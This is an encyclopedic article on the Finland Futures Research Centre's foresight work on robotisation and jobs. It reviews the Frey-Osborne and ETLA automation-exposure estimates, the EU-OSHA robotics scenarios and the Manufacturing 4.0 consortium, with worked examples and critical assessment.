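# The Finland Futures Research Centre on automation, artificial intelligence and the future of work

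## The centre, its methods and the Finnish debate about robots up to 2015

The Finland Futures Research Centre (FFRC) is a department of Turku School of Economics, the business faculty of the University of Turku in south-western Finland. Its staff study possible futures of technology, energy, work and society, partly as academic research and partly for public bodies and companies. Since 2013 its research director Jari Kaivo-oja and colleagues have written about robotisation (the spread of robots and other automatic machines into tasks that people do) and its possible effects on Finnish jobs, taxes and skills. Most of this work is scenarios and policy argument, while the figures that started the Finnish debate came from economists and engineers elsewhere.

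### The centre and its people

Three universities in Turku founded the centre in 1992 with a staff of three. The centre's *About the FFRC* lists more than fifty staff, 41 person-years of work in 2021 and 35 to 40 projects a year. That is about one person-year per project, before subtracting any time spent teaching, so a typical study is small. The centre is also a permanent adviser to the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future, which gives its researchers regular access to politicians.

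The Finland Futures Research Centre had a turnover of €2.74 million in 2021, and 75% of its funding came from outside the university. Project funders therefore paid for about €2 million of the year's work and basic funding for about €0.7 million. Some projects also combine the two kinds of money. The centre's share of the budget for a two-year project in Lapland that ended in September 2026 was €261,465. The EU and the Finnish government paid €209,172 of this, and the remaining fifth was self-funding. This reliance on outside money gives funders a large say in which questions the centre studies, but it isn't evidence that they influence its findings.

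Kaivo-oja holds a doctorate and adjunct professorships at the universities of Helsinki and Lapland. His University of Turku profile lists foresight methods, energy economics, innovation research and climate change among his fields, but not labour economics. It also lists earlier posts at the Academy of Finland and the technical research centre VTT. He approaches the subject of jobs as a planner and foresight specialist who works across many fields, and he has mostly relied on other people's employment estimates.

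Juha Kaskinen, who had run the centre since 2005, wrote in its newsletter, *Futuuri* (2025), that he would hand over to Toni Ahlqvist at the start of 2026. The University of Turku's profile of Ahlqvist, whose background is in technology foresight and economic geography, lists him as head of the centre. Kaivo-oja still works on the subject. The centre names him as its contact for DigiCompetent, a project running to February 2027 that helps small industrial firms take up new technology without harming well-being at work. Ahlqvist and Keijo Koskinen are the contacts for a project about data-driven factories in the life sciences.

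### How foresight works

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, done to inform present decisions. Its best-known product is the scenario, a coherent account of one possible future. In most foresight work, scenarios have no probabilities attached.

A common way to build scenarios is to pick two drivers that matter a great deal and whose direction nobody knows, give each of them two values, and combine them. Suppose a ministry wants to think about robots and public finances. It might choose the price of robots and the rules for sharing the gains. The two drivers then yield four scenarios:

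| | Tax and income rules stay as they are | New rules spread the gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots get cheaper slowly** | Little changes, and public revenue still rests on wages | Reform arrives before there is much to share |
| **Robots get cheaper quickly** | Profits grow while the wage tax base shrinks | Fewer people may work, but incomes hold up |

The ministry can now ask which of its present plans would fail in the lower left-hand box, and what early signs would show that the country was heading there. It cannot conclude that each box has a one-in-four chance, because the procedure does not estimate probabilities. The two drivers may also not be independent, since a rapid spread of robots could lead to new tax rules.

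The choice of drivers matters most because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three drivers with two values each give eight scenarios, and ten give 1,024. Tuomas Kuhmonen, who defended a doctoral thesis on this problem at Turku in November 2025, argues that decision-makers can use only a handful, so researchers need a disciplined and transparent way of discarding the rest. Kuhmonen studies food, energy and similar systems, and holds that people can anticipate them but not predict them.

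Petri Tapio and Sirkka Heinonen's review of the centre's first 25 years ends with four scenarios that the staff had made of the centre's next decade: a probable one, a moderately preferred one, a radical preferred one and a wild card, meaning an unlikely event with large effects. Because the set mixes what the staff wanted with what they thought likely, a reader has to check which kind of scenario each one is before treating it as a warning, a hope or a forecast.

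A Delphi study collects expert judgements instead of analysing drivers of change. The organisers send a panel questions, such as by what year robots will do half of warehouse work. The experts answer and give reasons, see the other answers and arguments, and may then revise their own. Repeated rounds show where the panel agrees and, often more usefully, why it disagrees, but not whether it is right. Experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out. The choice of panel also matters, since robot engineers may well answer differently from trade unionists.

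Technology roadmaps are more specific than scenarios. They show when their makers expect technologies to mature and what each one depends on, such as cheaper sensors or a change in the law. Finnish researchers have made them for robots too, including the ROSE project's *Robotics in Care Services* (2017), which set out future directions for care services and the technologies that assist them, with policy recommendations. If a roadmap gives dates, anyone can later compare them with what happened. Four scenarios are much harder to check, since almost any outcome will resemble one of them a little.

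The centre combines these techniques. In its *25 Years of Exploring the Futures*, Tapio and Heinonen name running such processes with experts and stakeholders as the centre's key competence. Such work can bring out assumptions, reveal that a plan suits only one future, and record what informed people believed at a given date. It cannot measure how many jobs robots have replaced or establish how many they will. That requires data on workers and firms, and a comparison with what would have happened without the machines.

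### Where the 47% and the one third came from

In September 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation (Frey and Osborne, 2013). They meant that computer-controlled equipment could take over these jobs, perhaps within a decade or two.

They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation requires. Matching it to employment statistics gave them 702 occupations with 138 million jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if the group judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

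To extend these 70 judgements to the whole list, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET variables that stand for what they called engineering bottlenecks, the abilities that machines found hardest to match. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality, knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). A classification algorithm learned from the 70 examples how the nine variables go together with the label. It gives each occupation a score *f*, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability:

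P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of about 0.85 means 70%. Frey and Osborne counted every occupation above 70% as high risk, and these occupations made up 47% of employment.

That probability is the chance that the people doing the labelling would have given a 1 to an occupation with these nine values. The labelling question did not cover what the machine would cost, whether an employer would want it, or when it would arrive; the timescale of a decade or two is a separate and rather loose judgement. The cut-off is also blunt, since an occupation at 71% adds all its workers to the total while one at 69% adds none.

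The labels also reflect what engineers thought in 2013. *The Future of Employment* treats creative and social work as safe for the next decade or two, and cites as evidence that chat programs had failed to convince judges in an annual contest that they were human. Large language models have since made that evidence out of date. So the estimate could be too high for jobs that are technically easy, but awkward or expensive, to automate, and too low for some office and creative work.

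Within four months, in January 2014, Mika Pajarinen and Petri Rouvinen of ETLA, the Research Institute of the Finnish Economy, published the Finnish figure in *Computerization Threatens One Third of Finnish Employment*. They converted the American probabilities to the international classification of occupations and applied them to Finnish employment in 2011, without making a new assessment of the technology. The conversion left 410 occupations, which covered 92% of Finnish employment, a share also given in HAMK Unlimited's *Ohjelmistorobotiikka osana muuttuvaa työelämää*.

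The high-risk share was 35.7%, against 49.2% for the United States on 2012 data. Part of that gap arises because Pajarinen and Rouvinen averaged the probabilities where several American occupations correspond to one Finnish category, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. Finnish freight handlers, for instance, got the mean of four American groups whose probabilities ranged from 7% for supervisors of aircraft loading to 85% for manual movers. When they applied the same coarser classification to the American data, the US share fell to 45.4%, which leaves a true difference of about ten percentage points. They attributed this to the different mix of occupations in the two countries.

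In Finland, the high-risk share was 50% in manufacturing, broadly defined, and 29% in services. Among the large occupations, shop assistants, secretaries and bank tellers were highly exposed, while nurses and child care workers had low exposure. Better-paid occupations were generally less exposed. A 2015 follow-up, *Computerization Threatens One-Third of Finnish and Norwegian Employment*, found the same overall share for both countries. Its near-identical wording suggests that it used the same Oxford probabilities. If so, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because an error in the 70 labels behind those probabilities would affect all of these results.

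Both 47% and one third are measures of exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks a technology could do or change. Exposure leads to job loss only if an employer finds the machine worth buying and laws, standards and customers allow it. The job must also disappear rather than change, and the people who lose it must fail to find other work. Pajarinen and Rouvinen acknowledged that their method ignored regulation, organisational habits and changes in the tasks within an occupation. They still expected too much job destruction and too little creation in the short run, possibly leading to stubborn unemployment, but this was a judgement about adjustment that does not follow from the 35.7%.

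The best-known objection concerns the unit of analysis. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued in 2016, using data from 21 OECD countries, that machines take over particular tasks and seldom whole occupations. A bank teller who no longer counts cash may spend the day advising customers. This is complementarity, where the machine supports a worker who keeps the job, as opposed to substitution, where it replaces the worker. An occupation-level score does not distinguish between them. Antti Kauhanen, a research director at ETLA, adds in a later review that the employment effects of automation probably depend on international trade, labour market institutions and political choices, and that there is still little research on any of these. If he is right, even a well-computed exposure score is not enough to determine those effects.

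### The call for a robotics policy

Kaivo-oja's *Robotisaation edut ja haasteet* ("The advantages and challenges of robotisation") appeared on a blog of Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, in April 2013, before the Oxford number was published (Kaivo-oja, 2013). Twenty years earlier, Tuokko and Lehtinen (1993) had discussed the idea of a national policy in *National policy for promotion of robotics R&D and diffusion/popularization in Finland*, a conference paper presented in Tokyo.

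The public attention was new. ScandAsia's *Finland needs a robotics policy* reposts a story by the public broadcaster Yle in which Kaivo-oja urges Finland to prepare for the effect of robots on working life. The repost is undated, but the story mentions the Oxford study, whose working paper is dated 17 September 2013, so it must be later. The story also calls the Finnish situation "similar" to the American one and does not use ETLA's lower figure from January 2014, which suggests the autumn of 2013. Finland held its first Robot Week in late November 2013, and the event's programme, *Robottiviikko* (2013), lists studio discussions available on Yle's online service Areena.

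He gave three reasons. First, South Korea, a technologically advanced society, had begun seven years earlier to consider how robots would affect it, and Finland should do the same "in the very near future". Second, if many people lost their jobs, the state would lose tax revenue, and profits from robots might end up in tax havens, so Finland would need new rules on both. Third, Finland would need a model that connected taxation with income distribution, perhaps with new kinds of social enterprise.

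The second reason is the most substantial, and it is conditional. The tax base erodes only if many jobs are lost, or at least if a large amount of income shifts from wages to profits. ScandAsia obscures this condition by reporting the Oxford result under a heading that almost half of current jobs could disappear. Kaivo-oja's argument does not depend on that figure, because a government may sensibly plan for a loss of revenue it thinks unlikely if the loss would be large and the planning costs little. He did not estimate the sums involved or propose a detailed tax, at least in this interview.

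The article opens by saying that experts want more emphasis on technology in schools. This argument comes from Risto Linturi, a futurologist at the company Sovelto, rather than from Kaivo-oja. Linturi expected cheap machines to create work as well as remove it. In his view, one person could run about twenty 3D printers, for no more than the price of a car, if schools taught the skills. This hopeful side of the debate also reached Parliament. *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* ("A hundred new opportunities for Finland"; Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2013) surveyed radical technologies for the Committee for the Future. Kaivo-oja later joined all three in writing an article on 3D printing, *New industrial platforms and radical technology foresight* (2018), which drew on Finnish foresight work from 2013.

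ScandAsia quotes no minister, official or member of parliament in reply to Kaivo-oja. The closest thing to an official answer was a resolution on intelligent robotics and automation that the Ministry of Transport and Communications presented in June 2016, though there is no sign that the ministry was responding to him. According to Telecompaper's *Finnish govt promotes intelligent robotics and automation* (2016), the resolution had 23 action points and aimed to make Finland a leading country in the field by 2025, with robots helping in health care, public administration and transport. The ministry's announced aim was to get more robots into use, whereas Kaivo-oja had asked how Finland would tax and share the income from them.

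## Robots and human work: the scenarios of 2015 to 2017

In 2015 Kaivo-oja turned his attention from Finnish taxes to European workplaces. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), an EU body in Bilbao that collects and shares knowledge about risks at work, commissioned him to write a long article on robotics. Over the next two years much the same material appeared as a short discussion paper, a working paper and a journal article.

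### One text in three versions

The short version is EU-OSHA's four-page *A review on the future of work* (2015). Its library record lists only the agency as author. According to the closing note in the French edition, *Perspectives sur le travail de demain*, the paper builds on a summary of the article commissioned from Kaivo-oja and includes comments from the agency's Focal Points, its network of national representatives. So the ideas are largely his, but not every sentence can safely be attributed to him.

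The Focal Points gave their comments in Bilbao on 11 June 2015, when they and the European Commission discussed three articles, on crowdsourcing, performance-enhancing drugs and robotics (EU-OSHA, *Focal Points Seminar on review articles in the future of work*). They met mainly to identify new risks to safety and health, which explains why the robotics paper covers accidents, training and liability more than the number of jobs.

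Kaivo-oja and Roth published the working paper *The Technological Future of Work and Robotics* the same year (2015). Steffen Roth was then at a business school in Rennes. They set out to examine trends in robotics, scenarios for working life, technology roadmaps and the EU's robotics strategy, with special attention to welfare, health and safety. Some passages are nearly word for word the same as in the agency's paper. For instance, the question "Is development going perhaps too fast?" follows a mention of high-speed computing in both texts.

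The working paper already carried the copyright line of Inderscience, which publishes the *International Journal of Technology Management*. The final version, *Futures of robotics. Human work in digital transformation* (Kaivo-oja, Roth and Westerlund, 2017), appeared in that journal, with Leo Westerlund of the Helsinki firm Aie as third author. It kept the working paper's structure and most of its abstract. The University of Turku lists the article as refereed. Because the three texts share so much, their agreement does not strengthen any claim they have in common.

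According to the French version, the erosion of medium-skilled work could eliminate about a third of all current jobs in the coming decades. The English version on OSHwiki, the agency's online encyclopedia, makes the same argument but omits this claim. The French version cites no source, though the figure matches the Finnish estimate of January 2014. If it does come from that estimate, the French version presents a measure of exposure to automation as a possible loss of jobs.

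Confidence also varies within the texts. Kaivo-oja and Roth write that ubiquitous computing (computing built into everyday objects and places) and robots will drastically change societies, and add "that much is certain". A few pages later they call the resulting qualitative changes almost impossible to predict. Both can be true, but being certain only that societies will change drastically is not much help to a ministry or an employer.

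### Complementarity, substitution and safety

According to OSHwiki, complementarity would be the least challenging future for society. Robots would mainly support workers, so people would not have to compete with them and most traditional roles would survive. But OSHwiki predicts that economic and productivity pressures will probably lead to substitution instead. Employers would then need fewer people for routine or clearly defined tasks, and demand would shift from less educated to highly educated workers.

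This argument is about what is easiest for society and does not show that complementarity would produce more or cost less. A firm that can save money by replacing a worker still has a reason to do so. The paper ends with eight fields for European co-operation, including safety requirements, ergonomic design, worker training and the regulation of care robots. None of the eight concerns wages, taxes or the ownership of robots, although Kaivo-oja had raised tax and income distribution in Finland two years earlier. This omission is understandable in a paper for a safety agency, but it means the paper proposes no response to the predicted pressure towards substitution.

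Safety complicates the preference further. The agency's paper sorts service robots into three classes:

- Class 1 robots replace people in dirty, hazardous or tedious work.
- Class 2 robots work closely with people, for example by carrying patients or assisting the elderly.
- Class 3 robots operate on people, as in surgery and rehabilitation.

According to the paper, robots would improve safety most by replacing people in unhealthy or dangerous environments, such as those with radioactive material or explosive air. This protects workers from injury, but they may lose their jobs. Complementarity, in which people work alongside robots, keeps them employed but often makes accidents harder to prevent because they remain within reach of the machine.

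The 2017 article summarises its safety argument as a "safety and health triangle". Its corners probably correspond to the three themes that the agency's paper names for a safety framework: technology management, regulation and good governance, and user interfaces and experiences. With a care robot, for example, the maker has to test the machine, the law has to specify who pays if it drops a patient, and the nurse has to understand what it is about to do. A failure in any one of these could cause harm even if the other two were in order.

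The paper acknowledges gaps in knowledge. Most people had never worked with a robot, and little was known about how robots affect the motivation and well-being of workers and managers. Liability for accidents in public places was unclear. Uniform safety guidelines were not possible because some applications were far more mature than others. These modest claims are better grounded than the employment forecasts because they describe the situation in 2015.

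### Four scenarios and the singularity

For the longer run, Kaivo-oja and colleagues build four scenarios from two developments, robotisation and humanisation. Humanisation is best understood here as the extent to which people shape work and technology around human needs. If each development can be strong or weak, there are four combinations:

| | Weak humanisation | Strong humanisation |
|---|---|---|
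| **Weak robotisation** | People keep the dull and dangerous tasks, and little is done to improve them | Work improves through better organisation more than through machines |
| **Strong robotisation** | Machines replace people wherever that is cheaper | Many robots, designed and used to support people |

The descriptions in the boxes illustrate the combinations. They are not forecasts, and like most foresight scenarios, the four have no probabilities assigned to them. The arrangement contributes to the debate by separating how many robots there are from how people live with them. In the bottom row, the technology is equally widespread in both boxes, but they differ in what employers, designers and governments do with it. The two developments may be linked, however, since rapid robotisation could make humanisation harder if substitution is as profitable as predicted in the agency's paper.

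The article also uses the idea of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines become better than people at improving machines and progress becomes too fast for people to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea, expected it around 2045. Another source is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on machines more intelligent than people. The singularity is a reason history might be a poor guide, because earlier machines left people many abilities to sell, whereas a machine that could learn any job cheaply might leave very few.

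Even without a singularity, mass unemployment would follow if machines became cheaper than ordinary workers at most of the jobs those workers can get. A warning about employment therefore does not depend on Kurzweil's date, and the singularity makes the article's argument more dramatic but not much stronger.

### Martin Ford's argument with 100 workers

The agency's paper recalls the Luddites, the English textile workers who protested against machines in the 19th century, and notes that fears of permanent unemployment have proved wrong time and again. It then asks whether markets will really always restore the balance. Kaivo-oja and colleagues turn this question into two hypotheses, which they take from Martin Ford, an American software entrepreneur who writes about automation:

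- **Hypothesis I:** the economy will always create jobs that average workers can do.
- **Hypothesis II:** at some point it will stop doing so.

Hypothesis II is about average people, so it could hold even if there were plenty of new work for exceptional engineers or artists, as long as most people could not do it. According to the argument, if the hypothesis is true, 50–60% of jobs might disappear. People without wages would buy less, firms would sell less and dismiss more staff, and the economy would fall into a depression.

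An invented example illustrates the steps. Suppose 100 workers each earn €1,000 a month and make one basket of goods a month, which sells for €1,000. They spend everything they earn, so they buy all 100 baskets. Then machines that cost nothing to run take over the work of 55 of them. The remaining 45 workers earn €45,000 in total. If the firms still sold all 100 baskets, their owners would gain the €55,000 saved in wages.

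Suppose next that nobody finds a new job, the price stays at €1,000, and the owners spend only a fifth of their gain, or €11,000. Total spending is then €56,000, and the firms sell 56 baskets instead of 100. If they cut people and machines in the same proportion, about 25 workers remain. As long as nothing else changes, sales in each round are the previous round's sales multiplied by

*w* + *c*(1 − *w*)

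where *w* is the share of sales income that goes to wages and *c* is the share of profits that owners spend. With *w* = 0.45 and *c* = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.56, so sales fall from 100 baskets to 56 and then to about 31. In a real economy savings, borrowing and unemployment benefits would slow the fall. If the owners spent all their profits, including on investment, *c* would be 1 and sales would not fall at all.

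Changing the assumptions gives very different results for the first month after the machines arrive:

| Invented case | People in work | Baskets sold |
|---|---|---|
| No new jobs, same price, owners spend a fifth of their gain | 45 | 56 |
| Owners spend €40,000 on new services that employ 40 people | 85 | 85 |
| Competition cuts the price of a basket to €450 | 45 | 100 |
| A tax takes €44,000 of the gain and pays €800 to each displaced worker | 45 | 91 |

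In the second case, the displaced workers find jobs because somebody wants to buy what they can now produce. This illustrates hypothesis I, which requires both customers and tasks that average workers can do better or more cheaply than machines. The third case has no slump, since €45,000 of wages now buys all 100 baskets, but the 55 people without work still have no income and buy nothing. In the fourth case, the owners keep €11,000 and spend a fifth of it, so sales mostly recover although no one has found a job.

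The example therefore separates two dangers that Ford's argument combines. Lasting unemployment follows if new jobs for average workers do not appear. A depression follows only if prices also do not fall enough and too little of the income from the machines reaches people who will spend it. A government could therefore prevent a depression without preventing lasting unemployment. The tax and income rules that Kaivo-oja had called for in Finland would help against a depression, but would not by themselves create jobs.

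Kaivo-oja and colleagues call the worst case unreasonable but also warn against wishful thinking. That position is defensible, yet they don't give even a rough probability, so readers cannot tell whether they put the risk of collapse at one in five or one in a thousand. Those two risks would justify very different policies.

### Borrowed figures and later events

The article takes its numbers from other sources. Besides Kurzweil, Bostrom and Ford, it draws on TechCast, an American service that pools expert estimates of when technologies will arrive, and on SPARC, the EU's robotics programme. Kurzweil extends past trends, while SPARC is a partnership between industry and the European Commission. Its purpose, as Kaivo-oja and Roth describe it, includes a world-leading position in the robotics market, so it knows the industry well and has a clear interest in promising results. The EU strategy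 quoted in the article lists job creation among the benefits of robots, which is hard to reconcile with a possible loss of more than half of all jobs.

The article contains no Finnish data, even though two of its three authors worked in Finland. It also does not compare firms that bought robots with similar firms that did not, so it cannot show which of Ford's hypotheses is closer to the truth. Hypothesis II is especially hard to test because it predicts that new jobs will eventually stop appearing but sets no date, so the appearance of new jobs in any given year does not contradict it.

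Two of the statements in this body of work are specific enough to check. The first is that about 50 billion smart objects would be communicating with each other and with people by 2020, a forecast that had circulated in the networking industry for several years. The market research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21.7 billion active connected devices at the end of 2020, or about 11.7 billion excluding phones, computers and similar equipment. The forecast was more than twice the first figure and more than four times the second.

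The argument about jobs did not depend on the number of connected fridges, so the error does not undermine it. But the error shows the danger of assuming that rapid growth will continue. Kaivo-oja and Roth relied on the same kind of reasoning when they described sensors, memory and processing speed as improving at roughly exponential rates. Even where components improve that quickly, firms still have to buy, install and maintain the equipment, which usually takes longer.

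The second statement is that Europe would face growing mass unemployment if the trends of the time continued. Unemployment instead fell from about 10% in 2015 to below 7% in 2019 and about 6% in 2024, according to Eurostat's figures for today's 27 EU member states. This does not strictly refute the warning, which was conditional, and many things besides robots affect unemployment. But a reader in 2017 who took it as a forecast for the next few years would have been wrong.

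Slow adoption may be part of the explanation. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, reports in *Automation, AI and the future of work* that robot use is still concentrated in large firms and manufacturing, while service robots are at an early stage. It finds that robots are for now changing jobs rather than eliminating them. They take over repetitive tasks, and workers move towards oversight, problem solving and technical support. This is closer to the complementarity preferred in the 2015 paper than to the substitution predicted there. The findings so far concern robots, so they are weaker evidence about software that does office work.

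### Reception

The short paper circulated most widely. EU-OSHA's *The future of work* offers it in 18 languages, including Finnish, and the agency's director, Christa Sedlatschek, mentioned it in EHS Today as one of three expert reviews published in 2015. A safety blog's *New Technologies Bring OSH Challenges in Future of Work* (2015) repeated its warnings about privacy, exaggerated expectations and complexity. Workplace Insight's *Effect of robots at work on people’s future wellbeing still very uncertain* took its headline from the lack of knowledge about well-being and also summarised the argument about substitution. None of this coverage tested or criticised the paper's claims.

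The journal article by Kaivo-oja and colleagues had a smaller audience. EconPapers lists three citations of it, and the copy on the research-sharing site SSRN shows 870 downloads. EconPapers mainly covers economics and may miss citations in futures studies or management, but there is still little sign that labour economists took up the article. No substantive published criticism of its four scenarios or its use of Ford has come to light, though with so few citations this should not be taken as agreement.

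EU-OSHA continued its foresight work but used other researchers for its next large study, a report on digitalisation and safety by Stacey, Ellwood and colleagues from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory and the firm SAMI Consulting. The agency presented the results as a guide for policy-makers, unions and employers (EU-OSHA, 2018). It returned to robots in *Advanced robotics and automation* (2022). The later work shows lasting interest in the subject, but not that the 2015 paper caused it.

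William Cockburn of the agency points out in *OSH in the future* (2021) that automation is an investment, and that employers are unlikely to make it where labour is cheap and profit margins are low. People may then keep the dirty, dangerous and dull jobs because a machine to do them is not worth the money. The 2015 paper had expected robots to take over many of these jobs. Cockburn's argument implies that automation may not make work safer, even when the technology works, unless governments make poor working conditions more expensive for employers. He also thinks the debate has focused too much on the number of jobs and too little on their quality, since a worker who keeps a job beside a robot may have to match its pace and see fewer colleagues.

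## Industry 4.0, big data and Finnish manufacturing since 2017

From 2017 Kaivo-oja wrote more about factories, and he considered Finland's possible earnings from automation as well as the risks to its workers. Most of this work concerns Industry 4.0, manufacturing that runs networked machines, sensors, data analysis and robots as one system. His closest co-authors at the centre were Mikkel Stein Knudsen and Theresa Lauraéus, and their largest project was Manufacturing 4.0, a consortium of four Finnish universities.

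### A spare part sent as a file

In *MFG40*, the consortium's own status report, Ullakko, Hillamo and colleagues explain the idea with an imagined repair. A Finnish manufacturer maintains a machine abroad under a service contract. Sensors in the machine detect that a part is failing and needs servicing within 20 hours to avoid worse damage. The machine alerts a technician, who buys a protected data file for the part from the manufacturer's online shop. The file goes to the nearest firm that sells time on a 3D printer. A few hours later the technician fits the new part, which nobody has had to store in a warehouse or fly across the world.

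For this to work, five conditions must be met: software that can predict the failure and identify the right part, a market for the data files, a network of trusted printing firms, printers that can make more intricate parts than those of the time, and technicians who understand both the software and the machine. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, and the chances were independent, all five would be met only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conditions probably support one another, so the true odds may be better, but meeting all five is still less likely than meeting any one of them.

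The example also leaves the effect on Finnish jobs unclear, because Finland keeps the design work, the data and the service contract while a foreign firm prints the part abroad. Ullakko and colleagues expect the same technologies to bring production back from East Asia. Both could happen, since local production moves work closer to customers, wherever they are. But Finland has a small home market and depends on exports, so it could lose factory work this way as well as gain it.

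### A strategy and a national data store

Kaivo-oja argued for a Finnish Industry 4.0 strategy in an interview with Innala (2017), *Teollinen vallankumous poistaa raja-aitoja* ("The industrial revolution removes barriers"). Sweden already had a clear strategy, and various groups in Denmark saw robots as a way to save the welfare state. Finland, by contrast, was digitising without a clear idea of why. He wanted a plan modelled on Germany's, or even on Japan's Society 5.0, which covers society as a whole.

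His most concrete proposal was a national "big-data lake", a large store where analysts could combine data from many sources, including both tables and unstructured material such as text. Statistics Finland, the national statistics office, would lead the project. The aim was to build the best such store in the world and use it first for health and social care, the labour market and education.

In the labour market, the store would link people's training and experience to vacancies. It would also help forecast which skills employers would need, so that schools could adjust. Innala's claim that big data could easily solve the mismatch between jobs and training seems too optimistic. Better data would help a welder who has not heard of a vacancy in the next town, but not one who lives 500 kilometres away or lacks the software skills the job requires.

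Kaivo-oja did recognise the problem of quality, asking who would take the trouble to organise the data well enough for people to dare to swim in the lake. Privacy does not come up in the interview, a serious omission because the store would begin with health records and employment histories. Finland later opened its health and social care data to researchers through Findata, a permit authority that started work in 2020 at the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare rather than at Statistics Finland. There is no sign that Kaivo-oja's proposal led to Findata.

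### The Manufacturing 4.0 consortium

LUT University, a technical and business university in Lappeenranta, led Manufacturing 4.0, with the universities of Turku, Helsinki and Jyväskylä as partners. Finland's Strategic Research Council, which pays for research on themes that the government chooses, funded the project. The first phase ran from 2018 to 2020 and the second from 2021 to 2023.

Research.fi's *Manufacturing 4.0* lists a grant of €279,910 to Kaivo-oja for the second phase but gives no figure for the first. The second-phase grants total about €1.68 million, counting a grant listed twice only once, so the centre received about a sixth. That is about €93,000 a year over three years, roughly the cost of one researcher.

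The centre's task was the future of manufacturing, and in particular a method for finding growth industries that suit a small country. As Ullakko and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Collect what bodies such as the Academy of Finland, Sitra, VTT and Parliament's Committee for the Future have already found out about promising fields. Nobody had yet analysed these findings together.
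2. Identify growing industries in which radically new products are possible.
3. Judge which of them suit a country of Finland's size, taking account of regional strengths, patents and trademarks.
4. Recommend research funding for the most promising ones.

A Delphi panel of experts would assess each field's market potential and Finland's ability to compete in it. These are sensible criteria for industrial policy, but neither measures employment. A software firm with a world market and 50 staff could score higher than a factory with 2,000. The panel might also favour the fields its members work in, which could bias its advice on who should get research money.

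The centre returned to growth in *Suomen tulevaisuuden kasvu- ja liiketoimintapotentiaalit* ("Finland's future growth and business potentials") (Lauraéus, Tinnilä and Kaivo-oja, 2021). The report's subtitle refers to new uses of technology for consumers and business but does not mention work.

The partners did the engineering and most of the social research. LUT worked on 3D printing, robots, remote control of machines and ways of valuing risky investments. Its engineers wanted to print devices with parts that move in a magnetic field. They also expected fast mobile networks to let people drive work machines remotely, which could expose Finnish machine operators to competition from anywhere in the world. Jyväskylä studied education, especially for adults who struggle with the demands of automated work. The social policy researchers planned to survey Finnish workers on how they see the risk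 of automation and to interview people who had lost jobs to it. They also planned a new social security model, which they would test on data about everyone born in Finland in 1987.

### Aims and results

According to its website, MFG 4.0, the project would examine how automated manufacturing of well-chosen products could increase jobs, and how the extra income could support people who had lost their jobs to automation. Kaivo-oja had raised the second question in 2013, when he asked for a model linking taxation with income distribution.

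Research Council of Finland's *Manufacturing 4.0* sets the original goals beside a public summary of the results:

| Goal at the start | Result at the end |
|---|---|
| Show how automated manufacturing could add jobs | No job numbers |
| Study how income from automation could support displaced workers | An international comparison of social security models and a knowledge base for reform |
| Explain what education Finland needs | Findings on learning with new technology, and support for design-based education |
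| Identify the technologies that drive change | Printing methods for parts that produce motion, and easier remote operation of machines |
| Explain what business models firms need | New methods for valuing strategic investments under great uncertainty |
| Draw up a roadmap of high-tech manufacturing | No mention of a roadmap |

The social security work addresses how to protect people's incomes and abilities when technology disrupts the labour market. But the summary omits how the state would collect the income from automated production and how much there would be, so the project answered only half of its second question. The summary also omits the centre's method for finding growth industries. The funder evidently did not present this method as a main result, but a one-paragraph public summary leaves a lot out, so the omission does not prove that the work failed.

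### Does automation bring factories back?

The centre came closest to providing employment evidence in these years with an article on nearshoring, which means locating production in a country close to the market. *Reimagining Finland as a Manufacturing Base* (Kaivo-oja, Knudsen and Lauraéus, 2018) begins with the loss of about 90,000 Finnish manufacturing jobs between 2007 and 2016, leaving 307,000. South-western Finland then recovered strongly, and the article uses two plants there as case studies.

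Meyer Turku, a German-owned shipyard, increased its revenue by 33% in 2016, to €792 million. Valmet Automotive, which builds cars under contract for Mercedes-Benz, grew from 2,300 employees in March 2017 to about 4,000 in February 2018. Kaivo-oja and colleagues treat both cases as weak signals, early signs of a change that nobody can yet confirm. In their view, Western European owners and customers had confidence in Finland, which had good infrastructure and lower average wages than Sweden, Germany or Denmark. They found no earlier peer-reviewed article that considered Finland as a nearshoring destination.

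They acknowledge that the method is fallible because newspapers may exaggerate local success, two good stories may be a coincidence, and people who look for signals tend to find the meaning they expect. The figures justify this caution. The article cites a news estimate of 30,000 new jobs in the region, but Valmet Automotive added about 1,700, or 6% of that. The region's machinery and vehicle industries did increase their share of the value added in Finnish manufacturing, from 1.04% in 2013 to 2.45% in 2016. That is rapid growth from a very small base, and new orders from a few large customers could explain it without Industry 4.0.

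The general argument that automation can bring production back is about costs. Suppose a part needs €40 of labour in Finland, or €10 in a low-wage country plus €15 for freight. The foreign part is cheaper, at €25. Now suppose automation removes three quarters of the labour in both places, and the machines cost the same everywhere. The Finnish part then costs €10 in labour, while the foreign one costs €17.50 including freight. Production moves to Finland, but each part needs only a quarter of the labour it did before. A region that had lost the factory gains back some of the jobs, while a region that had kept its factory may lose three quarters of its jobs unless sales grow.

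Ullakko and colleagues were thinking of Adidas, which had moved production of sports shoes from China to Germany after automating it and adopting 3D printing. In November 2019, however, Adidas announced that it would close the German plant and a similar one in the United States and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia. One company's decision doesn't settle whether automation brings production home, but it removes the consortium's main example. Production would also stay abroad in the invented calculation if freight cost less than €7.50 per part, because the foreign factory can install the same machines.

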